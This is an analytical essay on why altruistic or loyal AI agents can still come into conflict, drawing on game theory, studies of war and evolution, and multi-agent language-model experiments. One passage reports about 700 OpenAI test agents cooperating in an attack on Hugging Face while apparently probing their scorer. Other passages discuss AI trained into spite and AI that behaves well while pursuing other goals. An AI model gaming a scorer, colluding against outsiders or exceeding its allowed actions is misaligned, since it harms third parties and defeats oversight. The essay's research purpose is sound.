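Altruists can still clash in this way. In our example with α = 0.5, suppose A commits to accepting no less than 0.8 and B no less than 0.6. Each would have accepted the other's demand rather than fight, but the two demands add up to 1.4. If both parties were self-interested, each would have rejected the other's demand. Altruists have less to gain from such demands, but more of the demands they could make might succeed.

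Clifton suggests that agents could soften their commitments by agreeing in advance to try another bargaining procedure if the first one fails. Another proposal from the Center is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it protects as if it were important. An enemy could then threaten to press a meaningless button, and carrying out the threat would do little harm.

Clifton warns that tools for making commitments more credible could encourage agents to make threats more often, which could increase the total damage.

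### The case for making AI systems less spiteful

Some agents would fight even with full information and perfect commitments. Clifton gives the examples of an agent that only wants to minimise another agent's utility and one that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. He thinks these extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite still narrows the range of acceptable settlements, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

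The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This is broader than a negative altruism coefficient because it includes vengefulness towards rule-breakers and hatred of a particular group. An agent could therefore be friendly to most others and still count as spiteful.

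AI agents can become spiteful without anyone intending it. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest against its rivals, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores, and training may turn this tactic into a goal. An AI might also learn spite by imitating vengeful people, or because a willingness to fight at a loss makes others give in. The Center's researchers recommend judging agents by their absolute scores, training them on fewer zero-sum games, filtering vengeful behaviour out of the training data, and rewarding agents for benefiting others.

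One argument for focusing on spite is that removing it might help even if developers otherwise fail to give an AI the goals they intended. Without spite, an AI with the wrong goals would at least be less inclined to destroy value in a fight or to cause suffering deliberately. Agents also tend to protect their own goals, so removing spite early might have a lasting effect.

This is also where the plan is most likely to fail. If motives from early training shape an AI's final goals, developers have to predict which motives each environment will produce and how those motives will combine. If they don't shape its final goals, the plan requires the AI to adopt the goal that training rewards, rather than behave well while pursuing a different one. The researchers are not confident that either approach will work, and one of their open questions is how much ordinary training encourages spite.

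The changes also face practical difficulties. We may want an AI to punish others sometimes to deter bad behaviour, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether it punishes for that reason or because it enjoys the harm. Developers are also unlikely to adopt the changes if doing so makes an AI less competitive.

The change could even backfire, because competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. Suppose that in our model B is self-interested, makes the only offer and knows A's coefficient. B then has to give A about 0.57 if A is spiteful (α = −0.5), but only 0.5 if A is self-interested, so spite gets A's user about 0.07 more.

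The researchers expect this effect to be small because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may have chosen their bargaining policies beforehand. They also think that the change matters most for AI systems with the wrong goals, and that we need not mind if those systems get worse deals.

The researchers' point about ignorance is stronger than it may seem, because hidden spite can cause a fight without getting the spiteful agent a better offer. If B doesn't know that A is spiteful and offers 0.55, a self-interested A accepts, but an A with α = −0.5 fights, which leaves both users worse off than the deal would have. The researchers conclude only that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

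### Leaders who gain more from war than they risk

Fearon treats each state as a single actor. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses, although he thinks they are very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli build a model around such leaders in *Political Bias and War* (2007).

"Political Bias and War" defines a leader's political bias as her share of the gains from war divided by her share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who owns 10% of the country's wealth but would receive 30% of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs gains against losses as the country as a whole would. The gains can include fame or power as well as money. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

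In the main example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. A war costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain is 20 and its expected loss is 30, so an unbiased leader won't attack. A leader attacks if her bias is above 1.5, unless the other country pays her not to.

Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders never go to war if their countries can pay each other and enforce the agreement. They suggest that this explains why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming democratic leaders tend to be less biased. If either leader is biased enough, there may be no payment that prevents a war, even when both sides have full information and can keep their promises.

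Without enforcement, a payment can itself cause a war by making the recipient stronger. In one example, a payment of 8 keeps the peace, but after a payment of 10 the recipient would attack anyway, because the payment would raise its chance of victory from about one half to three quarters.

Citizens may still want a biased leader. Suppose each country can choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3, and agreements are enforceable. The table shows the expected change in each country's wealth, with A's listed first.

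| | B's leader has bias 1 | B's leader has bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's leader has bias 1** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A's leader has bias 3** | 10, −10 | −10, −10 |

A country with a biased leader can extract a payment of 10 from a neighbour whose leader is unbiased, but two biased leaders fight. Jackson and Morelli expect one country to choose a biased leader and the other an unbiased one. War can still break out if the countries choose their leaders before they know how much a victory would be worth. In a variant where the winner might take 60 instead of 40, a bias of 3 leads to war whenever the prize is 60, and a bias of 2 never does. By our calculation, citizens who choose first do better with a bias of 3 if the chance of the larger prize is below 20%.

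People who send AI agents to negotiate for them are in much the same position as these citizens. Each may want an agent that seems more willing to fight than she is, which would work against the Center's attempts to make AI systems less spiteful.

In this model, a leader is biased because she favours herself over her own citizens, so enough concern for them corrects the bias. Suppose the leader with 10% of the wealth and 30% of the spoils also gives her fellow citizens' payoffs a weight of 0.25. She then counts 47.5% of the gains and 32.5% of the losses, which lowers her effective bias from 3 to 1.46, and she no longer wants to attack. With a weight of 1 she would be unbiased, even if she cared nothing for the other country's citizens.

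## Altruism limited to one's own group or user

In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader who cares about her fellow citizens is less likely to start a war, because they bear most of the losses. A soldier who fights bears the losses herself, so the same concern can give her a reason to fight.

Suppose there are two groups of five agents, and any agent can attack the other group. An agent that attacks loses 1 unit, each of the four other members of its group gains 1 unit, and each of the five outsiders loses 1 unit.

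| Whose payoffs the agent cares about | Own cost | Value of group's gains | Value of outsiders' losses | Utility of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Its group's, with α = 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone's, with α = 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

Only the agent that cares exclusively about its own group attacks, even though the attack lowers the total payoff by 2. Its choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so if all ten agents are like this, they all attack. Each loses 1 by attacking, gains 4 from its companions' attacks and loses 5 from the outsiders' attacks, so it ends up with −2, whereas ten self-interested agents would each have stayed at 0.

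An agent can favor its own group and still refrain from attacking. If it gives its companions a weight of a and outsiders a weight of b, it attacks when 4a − 5b is above 1. Any b above 0.2 prevents the attack when a = 0.5, but b has to be above 0.6 when a = 1. A designer who makes an agent more devoted to its group may therefore also need to make it care more about outsiders.

### How altruism and war could have evolved together

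Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked how people willing to risk death for their group could have survived natural selection. In their simulation, each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists give up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which their group of 26 shares equally, so an altruist gets back less than a tenth of what she gives up. Tolerant people benefit from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only parochial altruists fight, because nobody else is both hostile to outsiders and willing to die for the group.

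There are twenty groups, and each meets another group once a generation. A meeting is more likely to turn hostile when the two groups contain more parochial people. Evenly matched groups tend to avoid war, so the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. If the shares are 60% and 40%, for example, the chance is 20%. A war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group in this example wins, half of the weaker group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places.

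Within each group, selection favours tolerant people who contribute nothing. Parochial altruists can spread only because groups with many of them win wars. The simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parochial altruists | 4% | About 67% |
| Share of meetings that are hostile | 24% | About 75% |

In the peaceful state, most people are tolerant and selfish. They get on well with other groups because they benefit from it, and they don't want to risk their lives for members of their own group. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans that is more than three times as high, so their result doesn't require an implausibly high death rate. A population can switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

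War is most frequent when between 40% and 70% of people are parochial altruists. Above 70%, most groups have so many fighters that they are evenly matched and deter each other. Wars also become rarer when groups are larger or people move between them more often, because the groups then differ less.

The model shows that altruism within groups could have evolved together with war, but not that it did. Choi and Bowles say that there is no evidence for the genes they assume, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's parochialism. The model also tracks only behaviour, so its altruists, who help their group at a loss to themselves, need not have a positive altruism coefficient.

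### Helping one's own group or harming the other

Someone who fights for her group may love its members, hate the enemy, or both. In our example, an agent that did not care about its companions would still attack if it placed a value above 0.2 on each unit an outsider lost. An observer who saw only the attack could not tell whether the agent was spiteful or devoted to its group.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, designed a game to separate the desire to help one's own group from the desire to hurt another. Members of two groups each receive some money, which they can keep or contribute to either of two pools. Both pools benefit the contributor's group at her own expense, but the second also harms the other group. People who only want to help their own group therefore have no reason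 to choose the second pool. Participants mainly chose the first.

We can add the same choice to our example by letting each agent give up 1 unit so that each companion gains 1 unit, with no effect on outsiders. An agent with α = 0.5 for its group will take this option if it cares about outsiders even slightly. Without the option, the same agent attacks, because attacking is the only way it can help its group. So a system's designer may be able to prevent some conflicts by adding such an option, without changing what any agent values.

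A later experiment supports this. Two groups of three people played repeatedly, and half of the groups had first been through a period of heightened conflict. Conflict between the groups fell significantly when people could help their own group without harming the other.

The groups in these laboratory games were artificial, so the participants had little reason to hate one another. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied football fans and supporters of political parties instead. They also added a version of the game in which participants could benefit their own group with or without helping the other one. Hostility played a larger part when participants could express it by withholding help, especially if the groups were strong enemies, than when they had to do harm.

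A single weight on outsiders' payoffs can't explain both results. When someone's own payoff is the same either way, avoiding harm to outsiders implies a positive weight, while withholding help from them implies a negative one. The participants seem to have treated a loss they caused differently from a gain they prevented, which the additive form of altruism doesn't allow.

People will do actual harm in some circumstances. Choi and Bowles describe an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which participants could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a third person. Each unit they spent cost the offender three. When the victim belonged to the participant's own language group, participants punished offenders from another language group more than offenders from their own. They may have been motivated by anger at the offence as much as by dislike of outsiders.

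### Loyal agents with different principals

An AI agent can be partial to a group without being altruistic. Suppose the five members of a group in our example let one AI agent decide for all of them. Its payoff from one attack is their combined gain, 4 − 1 = 3, so it attacks even if α = 0. Five self-interested people each deciding for themselves would not attack, because the attacker would bear the cost alone.

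Most AI agents serve a single user or company. Like Parfit's parents, two such agents can each be perfectly devoted to their own principal and still leave both principals worse off. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish problems of control, where an agent fails to do what its principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where agents fail to work well together.

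In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

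Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they tossed a coin to decide which of them took the autobahn, each would get 4 on average. This is a failure of cooperation, and it can happen even if both cars have exactly the same goals as their passengers. If a passenger would have preferred the view of the sea, her car also chose the wrong route for her, which is a failure of control.

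Sourbut and colleagues further divide each problem into alignment (what the agents want) and capability (how well they pursue it). This gives four measures, each from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent's choice comes to its best response to the others |
| **Cooperation** | How similar the agents' preferences are to a preference for their total welfare | How far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium |

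Perfect control can provably coexist with almost the worst possible result. Suppose two users get 100 each if their assistants help each other and 1 each if neither helps. If only one assistant helps, its user gets 0 and the other user gets 101. Two perfectly loyal and competent assistants will both refuse to help, so each user gets 1 instead of 100.

The two alignment measures also show how altruism affects an agent's relationship with its own user. We applied them, in the form Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, to the game from the first section in which each assistant can secure either 1 unit for its own user or 3 for the other assistant's user.

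| Altruism coefficient of both assistants | Alignment with own user | Alignment between assistants | Payoff to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 3 |

As the assistants become more altruistic, each becomes less aligned with its own user, yet both users do better. A developer who tested each assistant only against its own user's preferences would rate the least altruistic pair highest, even though that pair serves its users worst. But the developer would be right to be cautious about altruism if the other assistant might take help without returning it.

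Agents can improve their collective capability instead of becoming more altruistic. The two cars, for example, need only a coin flip and a way to hold each other to the result.

Even perfectly loyal and capable agents may favour one principal over another. Suppose one assistant counts its user's benefits in pence and the other in pounds. If they agree to maximise the sum of their utilities, they will mostly do what the first user wants. Unless the agents' utilities are on the same relative scale as those of their principals, Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee only that neither principal could do better without the other doing worse.

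They also tested the measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9, using 25 games for each setting. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Outside such simulations, capability is hard to measure because an observer who sees only what the agents achieved doesn't know what else they could have achieved.

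All four measures leave out people who have no agent in the game, so agents can score well on them while colluding against everyone else. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing harmed an outsider when they cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test's automated scorer worked, a motive that requires no altruism.

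### Do language-model agents favour their own group?

Psychologists have known since Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970 that people will favour their own group even if the groups are arbitrary and they gain nothing by it. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that language-model agents in arbitrarily labelled groups do the same when they divide points. When the agents interact repeatedly and can see the labels, they come to trust their own group more, and this builds up into lasting inequality. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents' bias when the prompt explicitly separates "us" from "them".

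The deciding agent usually gives up nothing in these experiments. In the original task of *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, eight agents in two groups play ten rounds. An agent splits ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and keeps none for itself. The paper's authors found no published experiment of this kind in which the deciding agent gave anything up.

When an agent loses nothing by helping, its choice shows whom it favours but not how much it would give up for them. An agent that places a weight of 0 on outsiders will give all ten points to its group whether its weight on the group is 0.01 or 0.5. But with a weight of 0.01, it would not attack in our example, because helping its four companions is worth only 0.04 to it. Experimenters who want to know whether in-group favour could cause conflict need to test whether agents will give up some of their own points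 to help their group.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found that labels can divide agents even when they share a goal. Its experiments used groups of 9 to 25 agents built on up to five openly available families of language models. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they voted to remove one another until only a few were left. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained anything extra if a member of its own model family was elected or survived.

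In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes. They scored how closely these clusters matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| What agents see | Match in leader election | Match in removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
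| True model families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled model families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

In the last row, the researchers told every agent that it belonged to the wrong model family, and the clusters mostly followed the false labels. Agents also split along arbitrary colour labels, so the reputations of the model families can't explain the whole effect. On average, groups with labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Labels also lowered the share of correct answers when the elected leader had to answer a difficult science question for the group.

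This was miscoordination rather than conflict, because every agent had the same objective. It doesn't show that the agents valued their own group's payoffs, since the groups had no separate payoffs. An agent that has to agree with somebody may follow those who share its label because the label is a convenient signal. When there are three or more labels, however, agents that follow this rule split among several choices.

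Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the software that manages them records which model is which. This is easy for a team with one owner, but harder for agents that bargain for different principals, because they usually need to know whom the others represent. The experiments covered only open models in simple text games.

Language-model agents can also fight members of their own group. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes one simulation with scarce resources in which some agents were instructed to put their own survival and reproduction first, but not to attack others of their type. One of them reasoned that another selfish agent was its most direct competitor, and attacked it in step 2. The victim never fought back. It spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with a coalition of agents that had moral prompts, but the coalition ignored it. In step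 15, the coalition killed the attacker.

This is a single case, and the attacker's reasoning came from a prompt about reproduction that few real assistants would receive. In our example, self-interest prevented the attack only because the agent would have lost more than it gained by attacking. When agents compete for scarce resources, a self-interested agent may gain from attacking anyone, including members of its own group.

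## Altruists who disagree about what is good

Two agents that each give every person's payoff the same weight can still clash. They may disagree about what will help, what is good for a person, or how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The Mohists thought that rival standards of right were enough to cause disorder. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists false beliefs and different notions of fairness among the reasons even intelligent agents may fail to cooperate.

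### Different beliefs about what will help

Suppose two assistants manage a town's fund and both value everyone's payoff equally. Each year they can either hire flood barriers, worth 10 to the town if the river floods and nothing if it doesn't, or run a clinic worth 4 either way. One assistant puts the chance of a flood at 80%, so it values the barriers at 8. The other puts it at 20% and values them at 2. The first would therefore hire the barriers and the second would run the clinic, even though they want the same thing for the town.

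If altruists disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can share it, and they have less reason to mislead each other than the states in Fearon's account of war. They still have some reason to, because an assistant that thinks its colleague misreads flood records may prefer to hide a record that the colleague would misinterpret.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a compromise for parties who continue to disagree. When a machine serves several people with different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy shifts priority over time towards those whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose our two assistants start with equal weight, so their average forecast is 50%. The barriers are then worth 5, and the assistants hire them. If the river floods, the first assistant's weight rises to 80%, because it had considered a flood four times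 as likely as the other had. If the year is dry, its weight falls to 20% and the combined forecast falls to 32%. The barriers are then worth only 3.2, so the assistants give the money to the clinic. Both can accept this arrangement because each expects its own forecasts to be more accurate.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the scheme gives a large advantage to whoever predicts best. Less informed parties might therefore want to trade some control for information, but it isn't clear how they would do so. MIRI also points out that the scheme doesn't yet give the parties a reason to report their beliefs and goals honestly.

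### Different views of a person's good

Some disagreements would remain even if the agents shared every forecast. Suppose two care assistants agree that an old man has a 30% chance of a bad fall if he goes home from hospital and a 5% chance in a care home. He wants to go home. One assistant measures the man's payoff by how far he gets what he wants, and the other by how long he is likely to stay healthy. Both may have an altruism coefficient (α) of 1, because α is the weight an agent puts on the man's payoff and does not specify what that payoff consists of.

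If the man wants to go home only because he thinks he won't fall, telling him the odds may end the disagreement. But if he knows the odds and still wants to go, asking him again isn't a neutral way to settle the disagreement, because treating his answer as final means adopting the first assistant's view. There are good reasons to adopt that view, including the harm an agent could do by overruling people whenever it thinks it knows better, but the second assistant would have to be persuaded by them.

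### Different rules for combining payoffs

Now suppose the agents agree on the facts and on what is good for each person. Two assistants must choose between a plan that gives one user 10 and the other 2, and a plan that gives each user 5 (our illustration).

| Rule | Plan giving 10 and 2 | Plan giving 5 and 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 12 | 10 | 10 and 2 |
| Highest product | 20 | 25 | 5 and 5 |
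| Highest minimum | 2 | 5 | 5 and 5 |

All three rules are impartial, in that swapping the two users' names would change nothing. If a plan works only when both assistants choose it, an assistant that maximises the sum and one that maximises the minimum can choose different plans and leave both users with nothing.

Greater altruism leads the assistants to agree only if they use the same rule for combining payoffs. If both add payoffs, the first user's assistant always prefers payoffs of 10 and 2, and the second user's assistant agrees once its α is above 0.6. If both add the logarithms of payoffs, which at α = 1 is equivalent to maximising their product, the second user's assistant always prefers 5 and 5, and the first user's assistant agrees once its α is above 0.76. If one adds payoffs and the other adds logarithms, they disagree at α = 1.

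Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whose position they would occupy. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) recounts that Rawls argued for the highest minimum and Harsanyi for the highest expected value, which favours the sum.

The three rules belong to one family and differ only in how strongly they count against inequality, a strength we call ρ. It is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product, and infinite for the minimum. When ρ is below 1, the agent raises each payoff to the power 1 − ρ before adding. By our calculation, the agent switches from preferring payoffs of 10 and 2 to preferring 5 and 5 when ρ reaches about 0.65. Two agents with similar attitudes to inequality could therefore choose different plans.

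The division with the highest product doesn't always have the highest minimum. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which two people divide three goods. One division gives them 80 and 40, which has the highest sum and, by our calculation, the highest product. Another gives them 45 and 65, which has the highest minimum. The only equal division gives them 35 each and leaves one good unused.

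An agent may also follow a rule that nobody chose for it. Hosseini and Khanna asked four language models from 2024 to find the fairest division in a set of problems. People often choose the most equal division, but the models rarely proposed it. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions instead, they consistently favoured equality. These models are now old, but newer ones could also end up with a rule nobody chose if developers test for fairness in only one format. Any benchmark also depends on a view of what is good. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by fairness multiplied by efficiency, and the ranking might change under another formula.

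### Agents trained to different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested how agents with different standards interact. They had in mind companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on what is fair.

In one game, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives the first player 4 and the second 1, while Stravinsky gives each player 2. Bach has the higher sum and Stravinsky has the higher minimum. Choosing the concert by a fair coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product.

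In another game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can pick up a "cooperation coin" only by reaching it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only one of them can take each "disagreement coin". Always sharing the cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff, but under a standard that penalises inequality, the player who gains less may sometimes take a disagreement coin.

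Stastny and colleagues trained one kind of agent to follow a joint plan that maximised a chosen standard, and to punish a partner that departed from the plan. The standard was either the sum of rewards or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simpler coin game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two games discussed before these, they did slightly worse if they shared a standard and much worse if their standards differed.

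The table gives the scores for the second game, where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards. "Either" means an agent that can switch between them.

| One player's standard | Other player: sum | Other player: less inequality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

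Agents that maximised the sum of rewards sometimes treated a partner's attempt to even them out as defection and punished it. This probably also explains why two players with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped standards. If the player who gains less expects no compensation, a partner willing to give it some has no reason to object.

Disagreement also arose without anyone choosing a standard. A second kind of agent learned by anticipating how its behaviour would affect its partner's learning. In the concert game, some pairs of these agents settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate.

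The remedy was to give an agent a list of standards. If its partner's behaviour fits a different standard, the agent draws again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that it classes as real defection. In the worst pairing, this raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player became flexible. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

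But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one will follow the inflexible agent's standard. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a policy that does well against many standards gives partners a reason to exploit it. A selfish company could therefore give its agent whichever respectable standard favours its user. In the concert game, the player who gets 4 from Bach would argue for maximising the sum, and the other player would argue for equality. Impartiality does limit what the players can claim. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), for example, no impartial rule would select (1, 11).

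These experiments used only two explicit standards, and the agents knew each other's rewards. In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues also discarded agents that settled on the equal outcome despite being trained to maximise the sum. The results therefore show what happens between agents that have learned different standards, but may overstate how often training agents on different standards leads to a clash.

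### Replacing the sum with proportional fairness

Developers could avoid the problem by all using the same rule. Xu and colleagues propose one, although they aim to make cooperation fairer rather than to make rival altruists agree. They object that maximising a sum can require extreme sacrifices, such as a healthy person giving a kidney to a stranger who needs it more.

Their alternative is proportional fairness, a standard that engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunications networks. An outcome is proportionally fair if, in any move away from it, the percentage losses are at least as large as the percentage gains. Xu and colleagues give each agent the utility

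U₁ = log p₁ + α log p₂

An earlier section gave the condition for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, α ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S). An α of 1 or less can meet this condition only if TS ≤ R², meaning the product of the two agents' payoffs is no higher when one exploits the other than when both cooperate.

Our example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. Two agents that add payoffs will not both cooperate even at α = 1, because the total is 12 when one exploits the other and only 10 when both cooperate. If they add the logarithms of payoffs instead, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when α is above 0.76. Xu and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma excludes this game, since it requires mutual cooperation to have a higher total than one-sided exploitation. That requirement assumes that the sum is the right measure of what the group prefers.

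For longer games, they apply the logarithm to each agent's expected reward over the whole game, so an agent can go unrewarded for a while if it gets its share later. They tested this in CleanUp, in which seven agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns no direct reward. At α = 1, agents trained on the sum collected about 40 apples per episode, and agents trained on proportional fairness collected about 120. With the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing.

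Xu and colleagues explain that agents trained to maximise the total ended up with a third as much because each agent's reward includes everyone else's, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. The result is evidence that proportional fairness is easier to learn from in this game. It does not show that agents who perfectly maximised the sum would collect fewer apples. Even with proportional fairness, groups with α = 1 did worst, and in the more stable of two training methods α = 0.7 did best. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports gains from combining altruism with a fairness term.

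Xu and colleagues used a single environment and have not proved that their training methods converge. Every agent in a group had the same rule, so we can't learn from the experiment how a proportionally fair agent would interact with one that maximises the sum.

### What a compromise needs

One might reply that impartial agents would compromise, because neither has a selfish stake and, in our example, each would rather accept the other's plan than leave the users with nothing.

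They could, for instance, hold a lottery with a one-third chance of 10 and 2 and a two-thirds chance of 5 and 5. The users would then expect 6.67 and 4. Both the sum-maximiser and the minimum-maximiser prefer this to the other's plan, and the product of the expected payoffs is higher than under either plan. The lottery is also proportionally fair, because switching to either plan would raise one user's expected payoff by the same percentage as it lowered the other's (50% for 10 and 2, 25% for 5 and 5).

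People seem to find the product a natural basis for compromise. Moore and colleagues asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equal groups. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another might cut it by $51 for all three. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts to help, 67% to 76% matched the product.

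The product also has a practical advantage, because measuring one user's payoff in pence instead of pounds doesn't change which plan has the highest product. But the product depends on what each user would get without a deal. If the first user could get 4 alone and the second nothing, the gains would be 6 and 2 from one plan and 1 and 5 from the other, so the plan that gives 10 and 2 would have the higher product.

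Agents can disagree about the compromise too. In our example, the sum-maximiser would rather toss a fair coin, while the minimum-maximiser prefers the lottery with odds of one in three. They need a procedure both accept without first agreeing on a rule. People sometimes already have a norm that provides one, though AI negotiators may not share it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), human players tended to offer one chip for each chip they asked for, although they had almost no reputation to protect.

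The agents also have to tell disagreement from betrayal, report their views honestly, and keep to the result. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tests such skills in a version of the board game Diplomacy. Everyone can benefit by disarming, but two players border the same neutral province and have to agree on who gets it.

How often agents would need these skills depends on the decisions they face. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product led to different choices in about 17% of scenarios with randomly generated payoffs, but in only 1.5% of cases in one large collection of moral dilemmas and under 1% in another about self-driving cars.

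If a plan gives one user 10 and the other −1, an agent that maximises the minimum payoff prefers to do nothing. It also prefers doing nothing to any lottery that might select the plan. A payment can solve this. If the first user pays the second 2, they end up with 8 and 1, which both agents prefer to doing nothing. In the original example, a payment of 4 turns 10 and 2 into 6 and 6, which is better than 5 and 5 by all three rules.

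Agents have to think of offering payments, however. Of the four models that Hosseini and Khanna tested, only GPT-4o used money to reduce inequality. Payments also work only when money can make up for the loss of a benefit, which may not be true of an old man's last years at home.

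## Exploitation, punishment and selection

An altruistic agent may meet partners that care only about their own users, as well as altruists that disagree with it about what is good. In the game of the two assistants, an assistant with α above 1/3 helps regardless of what its partner does. A self-interested partner doesn't help in return, so the altruist's user gets 0 and the partner's user gets 4.

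Suppose self-interested and altruistic assistants meet at random in a market, and customers switch to whichever kind earns more for its own user. A self-interested assistant earns 4 against an altruist and 1 against another self-interested assistant. An altruist earns 3 against another altruist and 0 against a self-interested assistant. The self-interested assistant earns 1 more against either opponent, so the altruists gradually disappear, even though each user would get 3 if all assistants were altruists and only 1 if all were self-interested.

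Altruists can survive if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Suppose an assistant meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random partner. An altruist then receives 3r more in help than a self-interested assistant does, but gives up 1 by helping, so altruists do better when r is above 1/3. A platform could match its assistants this way only if it could tell which ones were altruists.

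### Partners that take advantage

Repeated meetings protect a self-interested assistant better than an altruistic one. Two self-interested assistants that meet every day can keep each other helping, because each will stop if the other does. Suppose A has α = 0.5, and B is self-interested and has stopped helping. A's utility is 2 if it keeps helping and 1.5 if it stops too. If A thinks B will never change, it keeps helping, and B's user gets 4 every day. If A were self-interested, it would have stopped at once. B would have known this and kept helping, so A's user would have received 3 a day instead of nothing.

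A could still stop helping for a while, hoping that B gives in. A loses half a unit of utility each day it holds out, but a return to mutual help would give it 2.5 a day more than helping alone. B also has a reason to hold out, since its user gets 4 a day instead of 3 if A gives in first. A self-interested A would win this contest easily, because it prefers holding out to helping alone.

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued that altruistic relatives have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. They also argued that altruists may do something undesirable now to discourage others from exploiting them later.

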